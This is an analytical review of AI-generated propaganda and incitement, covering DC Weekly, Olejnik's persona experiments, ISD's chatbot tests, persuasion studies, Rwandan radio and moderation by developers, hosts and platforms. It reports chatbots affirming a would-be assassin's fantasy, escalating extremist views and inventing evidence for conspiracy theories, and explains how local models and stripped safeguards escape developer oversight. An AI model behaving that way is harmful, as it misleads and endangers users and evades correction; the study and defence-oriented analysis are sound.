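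DC Weekly existed to launder more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and members of Congress and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. Wack and colleagues think the routine articles, which made up most of the site's output, served mainly to make it look genuine. AI therefore helped the operation produce more cover, but the study doesn't show an increase in invented stories. The researchers also didn't count calls for violence.

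### Many political characters on one computer

Much political argument takes place in replies to other people rather than in articles like those DC Weekly published. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether four small models could write such replies in character. The models can run on a good home computer, where no AI company can see how they are used. Olejnik used only written instructions, with no training, to give each model eight characters ranging from far left to far right, each with a set manner and tone. The models then wrote replies as these characters for 180 discussions taken from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions.

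The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused. Median scores for how well the replies matched their character's style, tone and politics were between 4.1 and 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Depending on the model, between 42% and 64% of the far-left and far-right characters' replies to opening posts counted as extreme, as did between 69% and 85% of their replies to counter-arguments. The character mattered more than the model. With every model, at least 94% of an aggressive, sarcastic far-right character's replies to counter-arguments counted as extreme, compared with between 37% and 67% for an empathetic, analytical one.

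"Extreme" has a weaker meaning here than in the definition of extremist text. A reply qualified if it was forceful and had recognisable far-left or far-right themes, such as anti-capitalism or nationalism, so lawful partisan text could qualify. Forceful replies also scored higher, so the measure could miss a polite argument for taking away a minority's rights. One of the four models judged every reply, including its own, and no person checked the scores. The characters were consistent across many topics, but in each discussion they wrote only one reply to the opening post and a separate one to the counter-argument, so the experiment doesn't show that they would stay consistent in a long argument. Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone.

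Olejnik expects covert campaigns to prefer local models because a company that hosts a model can detect misuse and cut off access. DC Weekly's operators used OpenAI's model despite this risk, and accidentally revealed this by publishing the model's notes.

### Private conversations with chatbots

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. His is the best-known case of a chatbot drawing someone towards political violence, and it did not involve a recruiter. He had confided in an AI "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika and believed she was an angelic being guiding him. According to ISD, the chatbot did not explicitly advocate terrorism, but it affirmed his fantasy as it developed.

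ISD tested how ten chatbots respond to users with extremist interests. Its researchers posed as people drawn to antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant ideas, some curious, some already convinced and some considering action. They scored 1,800 replies from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical). Replies counted as high risk if they scored at least 4, meaning they clearly validated a harmful belief or did something worse.

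Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. The other nine chatbots, all mainstream products, gave 54 out of 1,620, or one in 30. Three companion apps accounted for 33 of those 54, and one of them, Nomi, for 22. ChatGPT and Claude gave none. Arya encouraged or escalated users' ideas most often when they had not yet adopted extremist views, doing so in 97% of its replies to them. Across all the chatbots, high-risk replies were more likely to support a conspiracy theory than to incite violence directly.

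These rates come from researchers' conversations with chatbots, so they don't show how often extremists or vulnerable people have such conversations, or whether the replies change anyone. ISD also cites the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, who judged that mainstream chatbots may pose a greater risk than purpose-built "terrorist chatbots". This could be true even though, in ISD's figures, Arya's rate of high-risk replies was 27 times the mainstream rate. Mainstream chatbots would produce more of these replies in total if they had more than 27 times as many such conversations, which is quite possible because hundreds of millions of people use them.

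### How often anyone has trained a model for propaganda

There are very few documented cases of people training a language model to produce extremist propaganda, and most of the known examples turn out not to fit that description.

| Case | Who was responsible | Where the slant came from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Islamic State and incel texts | Academics, for research | Fine-tuning |
| GPT-4chan | A YouTuber, as a prank | Fine-tuning |
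| Antisemitic version of Meta's Llama | 4chan users | Customisation, possibly by fine-tuning |
| Gab's chatbots | Gab | Instructions, and possibly training |
| DC Weekly | A Russian influence operation | Instructions |

The only plausible examples of extremists or their sympathisers training a model for their own use are the Llama chatbot that Baele mentions and perhaps Gab's. Writing instructions is easier than assembling a training set, and Olejnik's results suggest that instructions are often enough.

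The true number of trained models could be higher. Readers usually can't tell whether a post came from a fine-tuned model or an ordinary model with careful instructions, and a group that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own computer need not tell anyone. The short list is therefore good evidence that extremists have made little public use of models trained for the purpose, but weak evidence about private use. Because so few known cases involve such models, developers can achieve only a limited amount by filtering extremist text out of training data. Filtering would probably not have stopped DC Weekly, whose operators only needed a capable model to follow their instructions.

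### New scale or greater efficiency

Those who think AI allows propaganda on a new scale point to the resources it saves. Baele, who sets out both sides of the dispute, identifies time, money and skilled staff as the main limits on extremist propaganda, and AI reduces the need for all three. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. In one experiment, Olejnik's models wrote more than eleven times that number of short replies. This comparison overstates the models' advantage, because the agency's staff also made memes and ran 470 pages, accounts and groups. But a single person can now produce text in quantities that once required an organisation, in languages that person doesn't speak, and can have a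 model answer each reader individually, and no company can switch off a model that is running on a private computer.

Sceptics among terrorism scholars accept most of this but doubt that it will produce many more terrorists. They argue that relationships, grievances and circumstances radicalise people, and that a shortage of propaganda seldom held a movement back. Audiences ignore most of what they see and interpret the rest through what they already believe. More content also makes it harder for any one message to get attention, and opponents of extremism can use the same tools. AI may even damage a movement's authority, especially among jihadists, who are unlikely to accept a machine as a source of religious guidance. Sceptics also note that earlier warnings about terrorist cyberattacks have not come true. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, takes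 a position in between, expecting lower barriers to propaganda and recruitment but no overnight transformation.

Recent reports seem to weaken the sceptical argument that terrorist groups have been slow to adopt AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, described its factions using AI for weapons, tactical planning and reviews of past missions. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), by the researcher who interviewed them, adds that members said they had begun using AI years ago. However, rapid adoption does not show that AI propaganda works, so the sceptics' argument about audiences still stands.

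The total effect of propaganda is the number of texts multiplied by the readers per text and the share of readers persuaded, and the dispute is largely between people who focus on different factors. DC Weekly increased its number of articles by a factor of 2.4 with no clear loss in persuasiveness. If its audience had a fixed amount of reading time, the average article would have had only 42% as many readers as before (1 ÷ 2.4), and the total effect would have been unchanged. Wack and colleagues did not measure readership. More output may not bring more readers, since the Pravda network published millions of articles but had few visitors on at least one of its sites.

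AI is more likely to help a movement's propaganda when the movement has a potential audience it cannot reach. In the invented fishing country, suppose islander militants write only in the island language, which many young islanders on the mainland can no longer read. Translating one pamphlet would give the militants thousands of new potential readers, whereas another hundred pamphlets in the island language might add none. Anyone assessing a group should therefore find out what limited its propaganda before it had AI.

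## Estimating whether model output changes attitudes or behaviour

Researchers have run persuasion experiments with chatbots on roughly 100,000 people. Chatbots are good at changing opinions, but there is much less evidence on whether they change behaviour. None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot could lead someone to commit violence, and no ethics committee would approve such a test. The best evidence on violence comes from older media, chiefly radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Germany.

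### Persuasion in arranged conversations

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

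The models persuaded mainly by supplying a large number of factual-sounding claims. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The extra claims were often wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

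Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of the much larger GPT-4o. A group could therefore run a model on its own computer that is nearly as persuasive as a commercial chatbot.

Most propaganda, however, reaches people as posts or articles, which persuade less than conversations do. A conversation with GPT-4o had 41% more effect than a 200-word message written by the model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 had 52% more. The messages still had a substantial effect, of about 7 points. In *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, a survey experiment with 8,221 Americans, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) found that even the much older GPT-3 could write articles nearly as persuasive as real covert propaganda from Russia and Iran.

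Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. AI beat the 56 debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from writing more in the same time. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to, so the experiment doesn't show how AI compares with a recruiter who has become someone's friend.

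Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. This fading matters less for incitement to immediate violence than for a vote months away, because a short period of anger can be enough for a crowd to commit arson.

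These conversations all concerned lawful policy positions on subjects such as housing, transport and immigration. The experiments don't show whether people would resist much more strongly if a model argued for violence.

### Raising belief in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are more closely related to incitement, because belief in a secret plot can make violence look like self-defence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as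 persuasive as this version in both directions.

One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After talking to the ordinary GPT-4o, which invented evidence, the participant was 99% confident and wrote that "we need to stand up to people in power". A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered the participant's confidence to 10%. But in the first experiment, only 7% of those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory moved 40 points or more towards it.

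The effect varied greatly with the model and its instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, the rise in belief shrank to about 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points.

Participants in the last experiment also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to publish it. None of the models produced a statistically clear increase in willingness to post in favour of the theory. People who find a theory more believable may still hesitate to endorse it publicly, which would limit how much they spread it.

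### Eight weeks of covert argument

In these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a particular subject with a chatbot, usually for pay. In ordinary use, a chatbot's slant on a subject shows only when that subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of slant under these conditions. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

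For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued in a sentence or two, and only when this fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each user's view.

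| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of the argument, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support in an imagined ballot | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is small compared with ordinary disagreement. The one-percentage-point change is too small to distinguish from zero.

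The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject. This was despite the researchers adding economic news and suggested questions to the chatbot's home page when they saw low exposure after five weeks.

The figure of 0.034 is an average that includes the people who never met the subject. If the instruction had no effect on them, then its effect on the other 60% was

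0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations.

The assumption would be wrong if, for example, the instruction also changed the chatbot's tone in conversations that didn't mention basic income. Dividing by 60% also understates the effect of the argument itself, because that figure counts any mention of the subject. Velez and colleagues instead divide by 51 percentage points, the amount by which the instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue the assigned side. They get 0.068, which also assumes that the instruction made nobody less likely to hear that argument.

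Even 0.068 is less than a fifth of 0.36, so most of the gap must have other causes. The covert arguments were short, and some of their effect had probably faded by the final survey. The adjusted effect was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, though this comparison was not randomised. More exposure did not clearly increase persuasion. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. Participants who received the covert arguments rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

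This experiment is more informative than the arranged conversations for a regulator who fears that a company might quietly tilt a popular chatbot, and its results are fairly reassuring. They are less reassuring about radicalisation. The chatbot was held back by a shortage of openings, but a user who confides the same grievance every night keeps providing them. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, brought up his fantasy himself, and his companion chatbot affirmed it.

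### Support for political violence after Charlie Kirk's killing

Few persuasion experiments ask about violence, but *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) does. About a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the researchers recruited 1,042 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the killing. Half talked to a model that argued against those views. The rest either read a list of known facts or debated with a model about whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the debate about pets, the debunking conversation lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7.5 points out of 100.

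All participants then answered four questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Two asked whether people on their own political side were justified in using violence, either now or if the other party won the next presidential election. The other two asked whether it was acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders or to frighten its ordinary supporters online. The average score was 12.1 after the debunking conversation, 9.9 after the list of facts and 12.0 after the debate about pets, and the differences were not statistically detectable.

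This result provides little evidence about incitement. The model was arguing against conspiracy theories, so at most it could have been expected to reduce support for violence, which was already near the bottom of the scale. Asking the same four questions in the experiment where models promoted conspiracy theories would have been more informative. A small minority could also strongly support violence even with an average of 12.

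### Petitions and donations

Because people often hold an opinion for years without acting on it, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured acts as well as opinions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to a model. In the persuasive condition, the model urged participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required giving a name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

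AI can also persuade people to donate small sums. In the comparison with experts, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The study compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so it could have missed a moderate link between the two effects.

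The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but they increased signing mainly among those who already did. This is the most important detail for incitement, which is often addressed to people who already agree, like the eight former crewmates in the fishing example who had been discussing an attack. A sympathiser may decide to act without changing their opinion, so a study that measures only opinions would miss the effect.

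Signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk. Someone who attacks a person risks prison, injury and lasting guilt, and has to overcome a reluctance to hurt others. The 19.7-point result shows that a chatbot can move people from agreement to an easy, low-risk act, but no one can extrapolate from it to violence.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the killing in Rwanda was due to RTLM, the radio station whose founders the international tribunal later convicted. Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive the station while another nearby, behind a ridge, could not. If the ridges are unrelated to how violent a village would otherwise have been, comparing such villages resembles a random experiment. For 1,065 villages, the study predicted reception with radio engineering software and measured participation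 in the killing by the number of people local courts later prosecuted.

In simplified form, the estimate comes from the equation

log(people prosecuted) = *β* × (share of the village with reception) + other factors,

where the other factors include altitude, distance from the transmitter and local district. The estimates of *β* were close to 0.5. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, a village with full reception had roughly 65% more people prosecuted than a similar village with none. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a national station with much less extreme content, had no such effect, which suggests that the content of RTLM's broadcasts mattered.

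Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of about 51,000 people prosecuted nationwide, 10% of the total, to the station. Many of them may never have heard it. Reception in one village increased militia participation in other villages up to ten kilometres away, probably because listeners recruited their neighbours. This indirect effect accounts for about 16,000 militia members, and direct reception for about 6,000. An estimate that multiplies the number of texts by the readers per text and the share of readers persuaded would omit the people influenced indirectly, who were the larger group in this case.

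Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on who listened, and on average only about a third of households in the areas studied owned a radio. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, by the researcher Gordon Danning for the American free-speech group FIRE, summarises an article that questions whether the broadcasts led listeners to take part at all. The article focuses on the use of reception as a stand-in for listening. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of participation, since courts may have caught a larger share of the guilty in some villages than in others. A check using deaths reported in a household survey gave a result in the same direction as the main one, but the survey did not separate genocide deaths from others.

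The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed perpetrators and studied the timing and content of the broadcasts. His *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007) rejects the common view that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide, and finds that radio had an effect only in combination with the violence around it. The two studies can both be right. As Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* points out, an average effect of radio reception cannot disprove an argument about context, because every village in the comparison was in Rwanda during the genocide. The 10% estimate also attributes 90% of participation to other causes.

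The main reason not to apply these figures to chatbots is that RTLM was in effect the voice of a government that was organising the killing. Its broadcasts made clear that nobody would be punished for murdering Tutsi or taking their property, and that Hutu who refused to join in might be treated as enemies. Listeners had practical reasons to take this seriously. A chatbot's reply is not backed by armed force unless a government uses the chatbot in the same way.

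### Facebook, Twitter and hate crime

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose in Germany, crimes against refugees rose more in municipalities with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar ones. Local hostility might explain both the posts and the crimes, so they also looked at major Facebook and internet outages. An outage stops people from seeing posts without changing who lives in a place or what is in the news, so if the link weakens during outages, the posts themselves probably matter. Another summary of the work, with the same title, reports that the link did weaken, and that posts on subjects other than refugees did not predict attacks.

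The evidence concerns municipalities, so it doesn't show that any attacker had read a particular post. People may also change their movements or have difficulty reporting a crime on days with outages. The claim has become more modest since an early draft of *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, in which Müller and Schwarz (2018) wrote that outages "fully undo" the correlation. The summary of the published article makes no such statement.

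*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (Müller and Schwarz, 2023) also supports the general finding, using a different method. It reports a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries in American counties with more Twitter use. To separate the effect of Twitter from other differences between counties, the researchers used the locations of early users who had joined at a 2007 festival. Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted more hate crimes over the following days.

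Together, the German and American results are reasonable evidence that hostile posts can contribute to violence in a democracy. But people wrote those posts, some of them politicians with large followings, so the results may not apply to machine-written posts that few people read.

### When only a few readers matter

Experiments report average effects, so they can miss a change in a few people, even though one person is enough to carry out an attack. Suppose a million mainlanders in the fishing country rate their willingness to burn an islander's boat from 0 to 100, and a chatbot moves ten of them from 40 to 100, making them ready to do it. The average rises by 0.0006 points, which no survey would detect.

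A tiny shift in everyone could also matter. If willingness to commit violence follows a bell curve, and only people more than four standard deviations above the average ever act, about 32 people in a million would act. If a chatbot moved everyone 0.034 standard deviations toward violence, a number borrowed from the basic income experiment only for scale, that figure would rise to about 37, an increase of 15%. This result depends almost entirely on everyone moving equally. The increase would be zero if the people near the threshold ignored chatbots, and it could be many times larger if they trusted chatbots more than anyone else does.

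People differ in how far a chatbot can move them. When Costello and colleagues pooled their experiments on conspiracy theories, the estimated gap in belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further, and frequent users of AI moved less. Party, conservatism and religiosity made no reliable difference. The experiments did not try to identify people prone to violence, who may also be less likely to sign up for a paid survey and finish it.

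Measuring the effect on violence directly would take an enormous trial. If one person in 100,000 committed a violent political act each year, and a chatbot that incited violence doubled that rate, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants in total. Such a trial would also be indefensible, because its purpose would be to count the people the chatbot had made violent.

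Any estimate of the risk needs three numbers that nobody has published. The first is how many people close to violence discuss their grievances with chatbots. The second is how often the replies justify or urge violence, which can't be estimated from ISD's tests because its researchers played the users. The third is how many of these people then act but would not have done so without the chatbot. Developers could estimate the first two from their own records, with safeguards for privacy. The third can't be estimated from individual cases, because knowing that an attacker talked to a chatbot beforehand, as Chail did, doesn't show what he would have done without it.

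Chatbot outages might offer a partial substitute. Researchers could test whether recorded threats and hate crimes fall more during an outage in places where many people use the service than in places where few do, much as Müller and Schwarz did with Facebook. Terrorist attacks are too rare for this method, but threats may be common enough.

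## Moderating content at the developer, the model host and the platform

Companies must decide how to handle inciting text long before anyone can measure its effect on violence. A developer can act when it trains and runs a model, a host when it distributes copies of the model, and a platform when it carries what people post, but each company sees only part of this process.

| Company | What it can see | What it misses | What it can do |
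|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fine-tuning data, requests, replies and account history, if the model runs on its own servers | Where users post the text, and everything people do with downloaded copies | Screen data, train refusals, filter replies, close accounts |
| Host | A model's files, description and number of downloads | What people do with the model after downloading it | Restrict access or remove the model |
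| Platform | Posts, the accounts that spread them and readers' reactions | The request and instructions behind a post, and private conversations with chatbots elsewhere | Match known material, classify new text, limit its spread, label it or remove it |

### Screening fine-tuning data

OpenAI screens the text that customers submit for fine-tuning, and it accepted every dataset that Graham and colleagues submitted. Most of the datasets were factually defensible, but one, a set of 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety, was plainly false. The copy of GPT-4.1 trained on it gave dangerous advice on other subjects. When a user described skipping insulin because blocked chakras cause diabetes, the model replied that the pancreas recovers its function once the body's energy pathways are clear. On a 0-to-1 scale of how firmly a model corrects such delusions, this copy scored 0.10 and the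 original scored 0.74.

Stricter fact-checking would probably have caught the food safety answers, but it would not have caught the slanted economics answers, because each was defensible by itself. However, software can detect a slant when instructed to look for one. Six models from six companies labelled the music training answers and the answer options in the tests as left or right without seeing the researchers' labels. Their labels matched the researchers' in 92% of 3,107 judgments.

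Developers would have to decide what to do with slanted data. A trade union or a conservative newspaper may want a model that writes in its own voice, and its text is lawful. A developer that rejected every slanted dataset would turn away all such customers to stop the few whose models become extreme. It would also have to separate neutral text from partisan text, and careful readers often disagree about which is which.

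A better approach is to screen the data for plainly harmful items and then test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. The developer could block a model that has begun to justify violence but accept one that has only begun to favour tax cuts. Ordinary quality checks cannot replace this test. All the fine-tuned models except the one trained on false food safety advice scored within about one percentage point of the original on a school mathematics test, so a customer who checked only that score would not have noticed a problem.

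### Refusals, filters and closed accounts

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests and to answer political questions even-handedly. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) suggests that such training changes what a model writes more than how it represents politics internally. The study pushed the internal numbers of a base model and its fine-tuned version in partisan directions. On politically charged prompts, the base model wrote partisan text, while the fine-tuned version stayed balanced even though its internal partisan score moved just as far. The scores are averages over only 12 prompts. Tam also obtained partisan text from a model by a similar method, so other models may not stay as balanced.

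If the finding holds more widely, a model's balanced answers are good evidence about the version the developer tested but weak evidence about altered copies, because people who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also filter replies before users see them. The filter can check the user's request and the earlier conversation, which a platform that receives only the finished post cannot see. But many of the requests behind a propaganda campaign look ordinary. DC Weekly's operators asked a model to rewrite news stories, as a legitimate publisher might, and the clearest sign of misuse was their activity over several weeks.

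Developers therefore also review whole accounts. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, convened a working group on AI in 2025. The group's report (GIFCT, 2025) warns that early signs of misuse often look harmless in isolation. It also says that monitoring conflicts with privacy, because a developer that protects users' conversations more strictly can monitor them less. It lists technical locks against altering a model as a safeguard, but notes that hardware safeguards are mostly untested at scale.

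Closing an account stops a user only if they need that company's model. Olejnik's political characters ran on models that fit on a home computer, so no company could have cut off access. The working group concludes that safeguards can rarely prevent determined misuse. Account closures are more likely to stop people with little skill or patience, and to make misuse harder for everyone else.

Closing a user's account is sometimes not enough. The attacker in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it. According to Windeler and Rice, OpenAI did not contact local police about the potential threat, although its safety team had recommended doing so. This case involved planning rather than propaganda, but a developer that finds a user moving from grievance to preparing for violence must also decide whether to contact the police, and it needs a rule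 in advance for who decides and how quickly.

### Rules for model hosts

A host such as Hugging Face or GitHub stores models that other people have made. It can read a model's description and run its files, but it cannot track the model once somebody downloads it, so it has little time to act. Hugging Face acted against GPT-4chan within days, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,400 times.

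Removal still makes a model harder to find, and casual users may not look elsewhere. It works best early, so it is better for a host to review a risky model before listing it publicly than to wait for complaints. Reviewing every model in depth would take a lot of work. A host that tested a million models with 500 prompts each would have 500 million replies to grade. The host could start with models whose name, description or stated training data suggests an extremist source, but this check would miss models whose uploaders conceal the source.

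A ban on all models trained on extremist text would remove tools for fighting extremism. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) gave a text classifier extra training on about nine million posts each from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and a large incel forum. The classifier got better at judging how radical a text was and whether it needed intervention, even when the extra posts came from an ideology unrelated to the texts it was judging. A sensible rule would consider what a model does as well as its training data, because a classifier that returns a score is much less dangerous than a model that writes new posts.

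Hosts can also restrict access, for instance by requiring users to identify themselves and state a purpose. *IYKYK* provides its models and 19.4 million posts only to verified researchers, on request. Graham and colleagues released their training data and test questions but not their fine-tuned models. Neither choice prevents a determined person from repeating the work, since the forums are public and fine-tuning costs little. Hugging Face reasonably doubted access controls for GPT-4chan, because a single approved user could defeat them by sharing a copy.

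### Matching known material

Platforms can recognise a picture, video or document they have seen before by its hash, a numerical fingerprint calculated from the file. GIFCT runs a database through which its members share hashes of terrorist material without sharing the material itself. GIFCT (2025) reports in its review of 2024 that the database held about 2.3 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items. About 330,000 of the items were images, 78,000 were videos and only around 200 were texts, all connected with PDF documents.

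Text therefore makes up about one item in 2,000. The database suits attack videos and the manifestos that supporters keep reposting. It is of little use against text from a language model, because a newly generated paragraph isn't in any database and the model will usually word it differently the next time.

Companies also use the database in different ways, since each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match and nothing is removed automatically. These differences matter because about 76% of the hashes labelled by type of behaviour were marked as glorifying terrorism, and about 2% as imminent and credible threats. Much of the glorifying material would probably be lawful in the United States, but some of it could be a crime in Britain.

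### Recognising coded language

For new text, a platform needs a classifier, software that estimates whether a post belongs to a category. Classifiers have particular trouble with slang that extremist groups use among themselves. De Kock and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models whether specific words were in-group slang on Stormfront and on the incel forum, and compared their answers with those of doctoral researchers who study these groups.

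They scored the models with the F1 measure,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged words that really were slang, and recall is the share of slang words that the model found. The best model scored 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for the incel forum. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 1,401 of the 3,050 incel words were slang, compared with 399 of the 3,050 Stormfront words. A program that flagged every word without reading it would have scored about 63% on the incel list and 23% on the Stormfront list. Measured against that, the models did better on Stormfront than the raw scores suggest.

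Llama 3.3 defined incel terms much more accurately when it had context. Experts judged 44.7% of its definitions correct when the researchers gave it a term with almost no other information, and 90.3% when they gave it fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term. Some of the errors were serious. In one post, the model interpreted a phrase that means committing mass murder against women as experiencing extreme distress. A moderator relying on that translation might have offered sympathy to someone discussing mass murder.

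In the classification test, example posts generally helped models find more of the slang but also led them to flag more ordinary words. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may know more of the vocabulary, but the groups keep inventing words. De Kock and colleagues suggest that removing toxic text from pretraining data could be one reason models struggle with the slang. Forum members also use the same words to talk about exercise or films, so a platform that relied on slang to identify extremism would flag many harmless posts. It would also miss a call to violence in plain English.

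### Searching ten million posts

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, of which 1,000 are inciting, and its detector catches 90% of the inciting posts but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 inciting posts and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
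| Inciting | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |

The detector flags 900 posts correctly and 99,990 wrongly, so fewer than one flagged post in 100 is inciting. In general,

share of flags that are correct = *bs* ÷ (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of posts that are inciting, *s* is the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. Here *b* is only 0.0001, so even a small *f* dominates the result. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one mistake in every 11,000 harmless posts.

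If the platform deleted every post the detector flagged, it would remove about 111 harmless posts for each inciting one. If people checked the flagged posts instead, at 30 seconds each, they would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks for one person. Thirty seconds is also hardly enough to examine the context of a difficult post.

A second, equally accurate detector would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would confirm 810 of the inciting posts and only about 1,000 of the harmless ones, though the platform would miss another 90 inciting posts by requiring both detectors to flag a post. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a news report that quotes a violent speech or miss a coded phrase.

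Narrowing the search can help more than improving the detector. If the platform has good reason to examine a particular set of 10,000 posts, of which 100 are inciting, the original detector flags 90 posts correctly and 99 wrongly, so nearly half its flags are now right. User reports, links to a known campaign or a warning from another company can point the platform to such a set.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that scans private conversations for people planning attacks. A false alarm may send police to someone's home, so the developer has even more reason to have a trained reviewer check each case before reporting it.

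### Moderating models with a political persona

When a language model moderates content, its slant can affect which posts it flags. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* by having six models classify hateful text and memes while playing invented characters. They chose the characters with the most extreme results on the Political Compass Test.

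The characters barely changed the models' overall accuracy, so a platform that checked only accuracy would have missed that characters with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful. In the larger models, characters agreed more with others on their own side and less with those on the other. In a further test with political targets, characters tended to defend their own side's perspective.

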